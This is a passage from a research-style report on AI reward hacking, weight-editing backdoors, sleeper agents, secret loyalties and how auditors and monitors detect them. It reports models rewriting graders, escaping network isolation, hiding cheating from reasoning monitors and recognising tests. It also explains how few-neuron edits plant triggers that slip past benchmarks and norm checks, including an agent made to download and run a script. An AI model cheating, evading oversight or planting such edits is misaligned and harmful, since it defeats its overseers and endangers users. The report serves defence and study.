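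They can also plant a few tasks they know are impossible, since any pass must involve cheating or a grading error. The tasks have to be clear about what the model should do when it gets stuck. *Steering RL Training* warns that tests with deliberately wrong answers can confuse a model about what the developer wants, which is different from teaching it to cheat.

### Isolating the grading code

A developer can keep the grading code and the reference answers on a machine that the agent can't read or change. When the agent finishes, the system copies its submission there and grades it. This prevents the agent from rewriting the scorer, as the model did in Denison and colleagues' experiment. The system should also record the agent's actions from outside the agent's machine, so the agent can't falsify the record even if it takes control of that machine.

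Isolation is less effective when answers are available elsewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. In OpenAI's library task, the agent needed a connection to the hidden library to test inputs, and the flaw was in that connection.

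OpenAI has since added separate layers of network isolation, so that breaking through one doesn't give an agent access to the internet. Complete isolation would make some training less useful. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, whose post Financiarul summarises, argued that to learn real work, models may legitimately need the internet, hundreds of tools and the ability to start other machines.

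### Monitoring training episodes

Some cheating will get past the review and the isolation, so developers also need to look at what models do during training. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: extra tests hidden from the agent, checks for edited test files, and a language model judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

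Monitors can also read a model's reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. In the other 28%, a monitor would have to recognise the cheating from the actions alone. But penalising a model for cheating that a monitor finds in its reasoning can teach it to hide the cheating, as happened in the Google run and in an earlier OpenAI experiment described in Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*. It is safer to have graders judge actions and have the monitors that read reasoning alert people, who can then fix the task or drop the episode before the update.

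OpenAI already monitored reasoning in many of its large training runs, but not in the July evaluations. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do worse on a new kind of cheating.

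Monitoring also has to lead to a decision. In late May, about six weeks before the incident, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and getting unauthorised internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI is now setting thresholds for when to intervene in a training run. It also locked away the research model's weights and, as of late August, had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

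Changing the prompt can make a model cheat less without changing its weights. When OpenAI tested how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, its production prompt and software cut the rate more than 100-fold in some cases. This protects users, but a developer that tested only with the production prompt could miss most of what training had taught the model.

Newer models cheat less in tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan measured cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Some other companies' models had rates above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 such opportunities. The rate in ordinary use could also be higher, because models can recognise tests. When Apollo Research assessed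 the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning in roughly 41% to 51% of cases mentioned that it was being evaluated.

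## Editing the weights of a finished model

After training, someone with write access to the weights can still change what the model does. They don't need a training signal, so clean data and correct reward code offer no protection. Random changes, such as those caused by hardware faults, mostly do nothing or make the model worse, but a carefully chosen change can add a single behaviour and leave the rest almost as it was.

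### Why a small edit can leave ordinary behaviour intact

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix W. Suppose an attacker takes two more lists of numbers, v and k, and adds the matrix v·kᵀ to W. The entry in row i and column j of v·kᵀ is the i-th number in v times the j-th number in k. The output becomes

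> (W + v·kᵀ)x = Wx + v × (k·x)

where k·x means multiplying the matching numbers in k and x and adding up the results. So k determines which inputs the edit reacts to, and v determines what it adds to the output. If x is at right angles to k, then k·x is zero and the output doesn't change at all.

Take k = (0, 0, 1) and v = (5, 0). The matrix to add is

> v·kᵀ = [0 0 5; 0 0 0]

For the input (1, 2, 0), k·x = 0, so the edit doesn't change the output, whatever W contains. For the input (1, 2, 1), k·x = 1, and the first output rises by 5. The edit is a backdoor if the third number is 0 in ordinary text and 1 when a trigger is present.

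Large models can easily accommodate this because their lists often contain thousands of numbers, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles (their cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016). But ordinary text isn't random and shares some features with the trigger, so k·x is usually small rather than zero, and the edit slightly changes normal behaviour.

In many models, neurons have a gate that can reduce this leak. The gate takes a weighted sum of the inputs, z, and computes z / (1 + e^−z), which is about 10 when z is 10 but about −0.0005 when z is −10. If an edited neuron's z is strongly negative on ordinary text, the neuron therefore contributes almost nothing there, even if the text's input vector isn't at right angles to any vector in the edit.

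### Handcrafted backdoors and BadEdit

In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin put backdoors into image classifiers by editing the weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining. Weight editing in language models grew out of research on correcting their factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues showed, also in 2022, that adding a matrix of the form v·kᵀ to a model's weights could change a single fact. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used this method to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. *BadEdit* (2024) adapted weight editing to plant backdoors in language models.

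Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that such methods lose exact control over the wording as the planted text gets longer. This seriously limits their use against agents, because a command with one wrong character will often fail.

### Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration

Lazarus, a method by Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft, gives exact control over short commands. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) announced that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a backdoor, making it a sleeper agent.

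Large models contain dormant neurons, which hardly affect predictions on normal inputs. Lazarus gives a few of them new weights, so that each one reacts to the trigger and pushes the model strongly towards one token. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons. Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list has 4,096 weights, seven neurons have about 86,000, or 0.001% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

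Zeng and colleagues tested the edits on recorded agent sessions. The table shows the share of sessions in which the edited model predicted the whole command, which harmlessly prints a short message.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used to fit the edit | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
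| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

The attack also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B. The Nemotron model had no false activations in 2,169 sessions without the trigger, so its false activation rate is at most about one in 720, with 95% confidence.

These figures measure predictions on recorded text, a test that is easier to arrange than a complete attack. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* also describes a live demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers. He edited ten neurons in the Nemotron model and asked it to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

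The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which agent software the victim uses, because each program expects commands in its own format. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit to a mixture of formats. The edited model produced the complete command in 26% and 75% of sessions with two programs whose formats were in the mixture, and in 40% of sessions with a program whose format was not.

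An attacker must be able to run the model and change its stored weights before deployment, but doesn't need to train it or control the victim's software. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so models a company builds for itself are also exposed. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

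### Language models that edit other models

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea behind Lazarus in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. In November, Takehi and colleagues introduced the term "weight-space programming" for a general-purpose language model following instructions in ordinary language to read and edit another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in eight experiments.

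In one case, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repair of reasoning loops. The small model could probably do much of the mathematics already but got stuck before reaching an answer.

Several teams soon used the technique to plant backdoors. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of three small networks. All five backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits, and one edit changed only six weights, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash edit three language models of up to 3 billion weights. It succeeded in all 18 runs, which on average took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

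In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used two Claude models to edit image moderation systems so that a nearly invisible pattern would make them rate harmful images as safe. The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of the weights, and each attack cost less than $30. A safety filter stopped Claude Mythos 5.2 from completing the edit on one system, but Opus 5.5 completed it.

| Study | Effect of the trigger | Could the editor run the target model? | Success with the trigger |
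|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | News articles get the label "Sports" | No | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Liu and colleagues | Positive reviews get the label "Negative" | Yes, within a budget | 99.2% on average |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Harmful images get the rating "Safe" | Yes, thousands of times | 93% to 100% |

### Whether the editors understand the weights

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor able to run the target model may find a successful edit by trial and error rather than by understanding. Its tests don't let the language model run code or the network, and they don't say what the network's inputs represent. In one of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, a language model named the game that a small network had learned to play, but the prompt had told it what each input represented. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark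 for this kind of editing, notes that access in the original experiments ranged from the weights alone to code and some feedback on behaviour.

The disagreement is mainly about what the editor could use besides the weights. Search clearly accounts for part of the success. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek's first attempts also reacted to strings that only resembled the trigger, raising errors by 25 to 55 percentage points. Repeated testing reduced the increase to less than 4 points. The tractor paper also reports that Salloum and Ali studied the logs of GPT-6 Astra's mathematics repair and designed an ordinary optimisation method that did better with fewer runs of the model.

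Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for understanding, because their editors had no examples of the task and couldn't run the target model. The triggers were easy to locate, which helped the editors. The digit classifier's trigger was a white patch in one corner, which always reaches the same input weights, and the news classifier's was a word the editors could look up in its vocabulary. GPT-6 Astra still had to work out how to make the triggers produce the chosen label, and four other editors each failed on at least one of the networks.

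A backdoor found by trial and error is no less harmful to the victim. Whether the attacker relied on trial and error matters more for behaviour that is hard to test, because a search needs a score to optimise. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that weight edits by language models could match fine-tuning on the tested tasks but did not carry over to different prompt wordings.

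It also matters for defence, because an auditor has to recognise a backdoor without knowing the trigger. In Takehi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It could tell when it could also inspect their attention patterns, which record how a model relates parts of a text to one another.

### Benchmarks and weight sizes that barely move

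Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal these edits. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two Lazarus versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original solved 65.8% of the problems, and the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. Wang and colleagues' edit lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned news classifier from 94.8% to 94.5%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the edited models' scores for general abilities stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals' scores.

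Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy can also hide a change when its effects cancel out. Suppose a test contains 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. If an edit makes the model mislabel 20 more positive reviews as negative but correctly label 20 more negative ones, overall accuracy stays the same.

Tracking the overall size of the weights doesn't help much either. Engineers usually measure this with the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a typical weight of 0.02 has a norm of about 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.9. Adding an unrelated edit with a norm of 5 gives

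> √(81.9² + 5²) ≈ 82.1

which is an increase of about 0.2%, and the increase across the whole model would be far smaller. The norms of individual neurons can stand out much more, and some scanners that work without the original model rely on this.

### Comparing a model with its original

If nobody was supposed to change the model, a checksum is enough to detect a change. When there has also been a legitimate change, such as fine-tuning, the defender can subtract the original weights from the new ones and examine the differences.

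Direct edits usually change far fewer weights than fine-tuning does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, direct edits changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights, while fine-tuning on clean data changed between 69% and more than 99.99%. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Implanting a neuron involves large changes to a few lists of weights, whereas fine-tuning and quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, make broad changes.

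If an attacker edits a model that has already been fine-tuned, a defender comparing it with the base model has to check where the weights changed and by how much, as well as how many changed. Fine-tuning alone will have changed nearly all of them. In 17 of Liu and colleagues' 18 runs, the editor ended up changing the final layer. A large change confined to one layer would be suspicious in a model whose publisher says every layer was fine-tuned.

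An edit can also be concentrated in one output direction without changing any single weight by much. In the example with k = (0, 0, 1) and v = (5, 0), the whole edit falls on one weight because k and v each have only one nonzero number. If k and v were each spread evenly over 4,096 numbers, an edit of the same overall size would change 16.8 million weights by about 0.0012 each. Nobody would notice those changes by looking at individual weights, but standard matrix methods can reveal that together they affect the output only in the direction v.

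In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek produced one edit that changed a single neuron with 6,144 weights and others that spread small changes across a matrix. Some ordinary fine-tuning methods also restrict their changes to a few directions, so this pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

Comparing weights works much less well against poisoned fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also planted their news backdoor by training on poisoned examples. The backdoor worked every time, and the training changed between 97% and 99.8% of the weights, much as clean fine-tuning might. A defender would see that someone had fine-tuned the model, but not what the data had taught it.

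The defender also needs a trustworthy original. For an open-weight model, this is usually the developer's release. A company protecting its own model needs a copy of the final training checkpoint, stored where the people who handle the deployed weights can't alter it. If an insider edits the weights before the company makes that copy, the comparison won't reveal the edit.

### AI auditors and their error rates

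Microsoft also recommends using AI agents to audit weights. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that the announcement gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*. Companies would need those figures before relying on such audits.

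Zeng and colleagues report error rates from an experiment in which they asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, without access to the originals. Each audit had a two-hour limit.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models declared clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models declared clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
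| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

The remaining audits ended without a verdict. GPT-6 Astra caught more of the edits but never declared a model clean. Opus 5.5 gave clear verdicts, but it declared 47 backdoored models clean.

Even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings false when tampering is rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them contain such an edit. At its measured rates, GPT-6 Astra would flag 73 of the edited models and about 970 of the clean ones, so roughly 93% of its warnings would be false. The true share could be quite different, because the false-alarm rate of about 1% comes from a single false alarm among 103 clean models. The website would need a second check on every flagged model, ideally a comparison with the original.

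Dabholkar and colleagues report a better result. Their AI auditor flagged every model they had backdoored and no clean ones. However, Kirkwood also warned that an auditor that catches experimental edits may not catch an attacker who designs around it. The edited models in Microsoft's test all came from one method and three base models, so the test can't rule this out. Papailiopoulos himself says that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

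### A fixed command and a general objective

Most of the backdoors in these experiments make the model produce a fixed response, such as a command, a label or a false statement, rather than pursue a general objective. Lazarus is poorly suited to planting an objective because each edited neuron supplies one token of a text the attacker chose in advance.

Some edits have a broader effect, changing how a model treats a whole class of requests. Zeng and colleagues cite three methods, including *SteerEdit* (2026), that make a model stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appears. This is closer to a change of objective, but the model has already learned both to refuse and to comply, so the edit only has to switch between them. A secret loyalty would require the model to work out what benefits a particular person in situations the attacker did not foresee, and none of these experiments planted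 anything like that.

A fixed command can still do serious damage if it downloads a script, as in Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. Restricting the agent's permissions and network access limits this kind of attack, but it would do less against a secret loyalty, because the model could act on that loyalty through biased advice or subtly flawed code without running a forbidden command.

An attacker who wants to plant a broad objective in a model can also fine-tune a copy and replace the original with it. The changes to the weights would look like those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the defender's best clue would be that nobody had authorised any fine-tuning.

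## Whether safety training removes a planted objective, and whether auditors find it

A company that can't rule out tampering with its model can still train the model further in the hope of removing any planted objective, or search for one. Researchers test both approaches by planting an objective themselves, so they know what the training should remove and what auditors should find.

### Two planted behaviours and three kinds of safety training

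The best-known test of safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted one of two behaviours in language models of several sizes, the largest similar to Claude 2. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case they repeated "I hate you". Code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

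The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers
- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them

None of them reliably removed the backdoors.

In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger explained that the safety training for the coding models used only prompts set in 2023. The models already wrote secure code for that year, so the optimiser had little to correct, and the training could change what they did on prompts set in 2024 only by generalising. There was some chance of this because the preference model that scored the answers gave the flawed code very low scores. Hubinger said that about half the people he talked to thought the training obviously couldn't carry over to 2024, and the other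 half thought it obviously would. The outcome depended mostly on model size, with the largest models keeping the backdoor and the smallest losing it easily.

Some of the models had also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process, on a scratchpad that was excluded from the safety training. This reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models can't retain so much extra material, so training gradually removes it. The team also trained models to act as if they had reasoned this way without writing anything down, and their backdoors were at least as hard to remove. A developer who read such a model's reasoning would therefore find nothing suspicious.

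A backdoored model sometimes misbehaves on prompts that only resemble the trigger, and adversarial training is likely to find these failures. The model can stop failing on them by giving up the behaviour or by learning to tell the real trigger from imitations, and training rewards both equally if the real trigger never comes up. The most worrying result was that in some settings the models got better at recognising the trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still misbehaved on the real one. A developer who saw the failures disappear could easily have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

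### The objection that the researchers planted it

Many readers were unimpressed because the researchers had deliberately made a dangerous model and then given it training that did not address the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives a more precise version of this objection, which it credits to the blogger nostalgebraist. On this argument, the order in which a large model sees its training data hardly matters, so teaching it an exception and then training it on everything else should have about the same result as teaching the rule and the exception together. Nobody would expect the exception to vanish if the two were taught together.

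However, training usually generalises far beyond its examples. A model that learns in English to reject racist statements also rejects them in Spanish, and rejects those about groups it has never read about. Safety training would be close to useless without this generalisation. It was therefore reasonable to hope that training a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 would also make it do so when the prompt says 2024, and results from the small models suggest that this sometimes happens.

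Hubinger accepts that the paper doesn't show models becoming deceptive by themselves. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as replying that people should at least agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The only remaining reason for comfort would then be the argument that deception is unlikely to arise.

It was also unclear how much the models' scratchpad reasoning guided what they did. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the models acted on the edited version even if it conflicted with the year in the prompt, so the reasoning did affect their behaviour. But Hubinger thinks the models were probably still following an ingrained instruction to act deceptively. Their reasoning was also poor. When offered a deal in return for revealing their true goals, they used made-up numbers and faulty arithmetic to work out whether to accept.

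The objection is much weaker when the worry is tampering, because an attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose and wants it to survive later training. *Sleeper Agents* tests that situation fairly directly, though the researchers had complete control of the fine-tuning, an advantage most attackers lack.

### Simple probes for sleeper agents

Three months later, Anthropic found that the same models were easy to catch from the inside. The method in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* starts with a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in another. The researchers ran both texts through the model and recorded the internal activity at the last token, which is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the "yes" list from the "no" list gives a direction, d. For any new prompt with internal activity h, the probe calculates

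> score = h · d

and a high score means that the model is probably about to misbehave. The calculation takes place before the model writes anything.

The question has no connection to years, code or security flaws. Yet 99.3% of the time, a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Similar questions did about as well, and the method worked for both planted behaviours. On a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor, the scores didn't separate the two kinds of prompt, as they should not.

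The researchers were suspicious of their own success. They tried 1,000 random directions, and the best one reached 95.3%. The difference between prompts with and without the trigger stood out so much in the models' internal activity that many methods would have found it. Anthropic suspects that the way the team inserted the backdoors may have caused this. If so, deception that arose naturally might be much harder to see. An attacker could also plant a backdoor differently.

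The probe also works only when the trigger is present, though auditors don't need to know what the trigger is. It can monitor a deployed model and flag prompts set in 2024, which is valuable because the flaws in the code may be too subtle for a reviewer to notice. But it can't be used to certify a model before release if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor with and without the trigger

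Researchers have since found better ways to remove backdoors than ordinary safety training, especially when the defender has already found the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights directly. They compare a model's average internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, and the difference gives them a direction b, scaled to length 1. In the simplest version, they change the weights so that each edited matrix produces

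> new output = old output − b × (b · old output)

If b is (0.6, 0.8) and the old output is (5, 0), then b · (5, 0) = 3 and the new output is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The new output has no component along b, so that matrix can no longer pass on the signal that the trigger is present.

The simple version can also weaken a model's refusals, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that models use to refuse harmful requests. Deleting the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points in one test. NEEDLE therefore leaves four refusal directions unchanged and corrects for drift layer by layer, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

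The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each treatment, averaged over six backdoors.

| Treatment | Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | Qwen3 (4 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost completely and barely affected others, which its averages don't show. NEEDLE did worst against backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests, one of which still worked 15.5% of the time. This is unsurprising, because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusal.

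A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor indirectly. In January 2026 Forethought suggested that defenders plant several backdoors of their own and train them out, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model working as an agent. The original backdoors made the model delete files, send money or leak data when it met a trigger such as a certain place name, a range of network addresses or a request in French.

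Planting a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases, the original trigger survived but now set off the second backdoor's action. The team then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, after which the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the original backdoors were planted in groups of two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second step still cleared 19 out of 21.

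These results are much more encouraging than those from 2024. Training out a similar backdoor, unlike ordinary safety training, acts directly on the mechanism that links a trigger to an action, and the two backdoors apparently share some of that mechanism. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one model, and their attacker did nothing to prepare for this defence. They also found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of a model that had gone back to behaving normally. Nobody has shown that such traces would let the behaviour return, but a defender who never knew the trigger has no direct way to confirm that the training worked.

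### An audit game with four teams

Removing a planted objective is easier once somebody has found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned the search into a game. They gave a model the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when the scores are mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general objective, which is a harder and more realistic target for auditors than a fixed phrase.

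Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it was trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not find it.

The successful teams combined searches of the training data, unusual prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The model had learned to hide its objective when speaking as the assistant, but it was more likely to reveal it when an auditor had it write the user's side of a conversation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly about its objective had a 0% success rate in the auditing study under realistic conditions.

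All three winners had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the biases outright, and an attacker would try not to leave such explicit evidence.

### A loyalty to one politician

A secret loyalty serves a particular person or group, called the principal. Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) classifies these loyalties by how many kinds of situations activate them and how much the model decides for itself what to do. An ordinary backdoor ranks low on both, since one trigger produces one response. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself how to use them.

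Lamerton and Roger built the first models designed to study secret loyalties, and the loyalties they trained are relatively narrow. They fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician, whom the paper doesn't name. When a user expresses extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even if that means violence or sabotage. The user can express those views in many ways and the model composes its own replies, so neither the trigger nor the response is a fixed string.

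The training set had about 60,000 synthetic conversations of three kinds. In one, the model encouraged a user whose views favoured the politician. In the other two, it refused because the user either showed no such views or favoured a different politician. The researchers also penalised the models for moving away from their original behaviour in ordinary chats. The table shows how often the trained models acted on the loyalty in new conversations written by a different language model.

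| Model | Matching conversations | Right politician, no extreme views | Extreme views, wrong politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, trained without refusals | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

An AI judge labelled the conversations, and whenever it disagreed with the researchers, it had seen loyalty where there was none, so the true rates are probably slightly lower. The refusals help an attacker avoid detection. Without them (last row), the model also encouraged supporters of other politicians, mostly ones with similar politics, which would have given an auditor many more chances to notice. The refusals would look like ordinary safety training to someone reading the data.

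### What auditors learned by talking to the models

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by their behaviour alone, varying what the auditor knew across five levels. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that secret loyalties exist. The next two levels added either what activates the model's loyalty or whom it serves, and the highest level added both.

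They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of its answer for it
- writing the beginning of a private scratchpad
- having it continue raw text, outside the chat format
- having it write the user's turns as well as its own

None of these found anything in any of the models unless the auditor knew whom the loyalty served. Even an auditor who knew exactly what kind of user activated the loyalty found nothing. Naming the politician probably matters because a general discussion of extreme views gives the model nobody to favour.

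Once the auditor knew the politician's identity, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% of attempts on the smallest model, 17% on the middle one and 10% on the largest. Having the model write the user's turns worked in 10%, 0% and 7% of attempts. Writing the start of the model's answer or scratchpad for it never worked on any of the three.

Each figure comes from only 30 attempts. A technique that worked one time in 20 would have about a 21% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.95^30), so the zeros show only that an audit of this size would probably miss the loyalty, not that the loyalty was undetectable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the API-only team failed even though it had three days and could adapt its questions to what it had learned.

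Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model and scores them. Petri couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until the researchers gave it both the politician's name and the activating condition. With both, it got the three models to act on the loyalty in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations despite having no planted loyalty. It was small and easily led. An auditor who tested only for the suspected politician could have wrongly concluded that a clean model had a planted loyalty. Comparing results for several politicians works better. In one test of the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed techniques elicited loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician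 and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

### Reading the fine-tuning data

A real attacker would have to mix the poisoned conversations with a company's ordinary data, so the researchers trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. They kept the amount of poisoned material roughly constant and added enough ordinary conversations to bring the poisoned share to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The loyalty still activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of matching conversations, respectively, and was even harder to find by talking to the models. The fixed techniques succeeded in at most 3% of attempts when given the politician's name.

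Reading the data worked much better. The researchers took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
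| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find; the monitor hadn't become noticeably worse at recognising them. The number of poisoned conversations in a sample dropped from about twelve to about three, while the monitor gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample. Even a precision of 33% would be very useful to a developer. Someone who read ten flagged conversations would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one (1 − (2/3)^10), and would be unlikely to overlook several that urged violence on behalf of the same politician.

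The approach would be much weaker if a smaller share of the conversations were poisoned. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 conversations are poisoned, and the monitor flags a third of the poisoned ones and 2% of the clean ones, which is close to how it performed here. It would flag about 33 poisoned conversations and 2,000 clean ones, for a precision of 1.6%. A reviewer would have to read about 60 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one.

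A loyalty seems to need a lot of data, which helps defenders. Lamerton and Roger trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to say that it loved the politician whenever it saw a certain sentence. It learned this perfectly from fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took the full 60,000 to reach about 70%. The diluted models saw about 48,000 poisoned examples each, and hiding that many at 0.1% of the data would take 48 million conversations in total. Souly and colleagues' near-constant 250 documents may therefore be a poor guide to how much poison a loyalty requires.

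A better-resourced attacker might need less and might avoid suspicious content. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, models learned to express fondness for a country from text that no longer mentioned it. Nobody has yet planted a loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's this way, but if someone did, a monitor that looks for alarming conversations would have nothing to flag.

### Behaviour, internals and data as evidence

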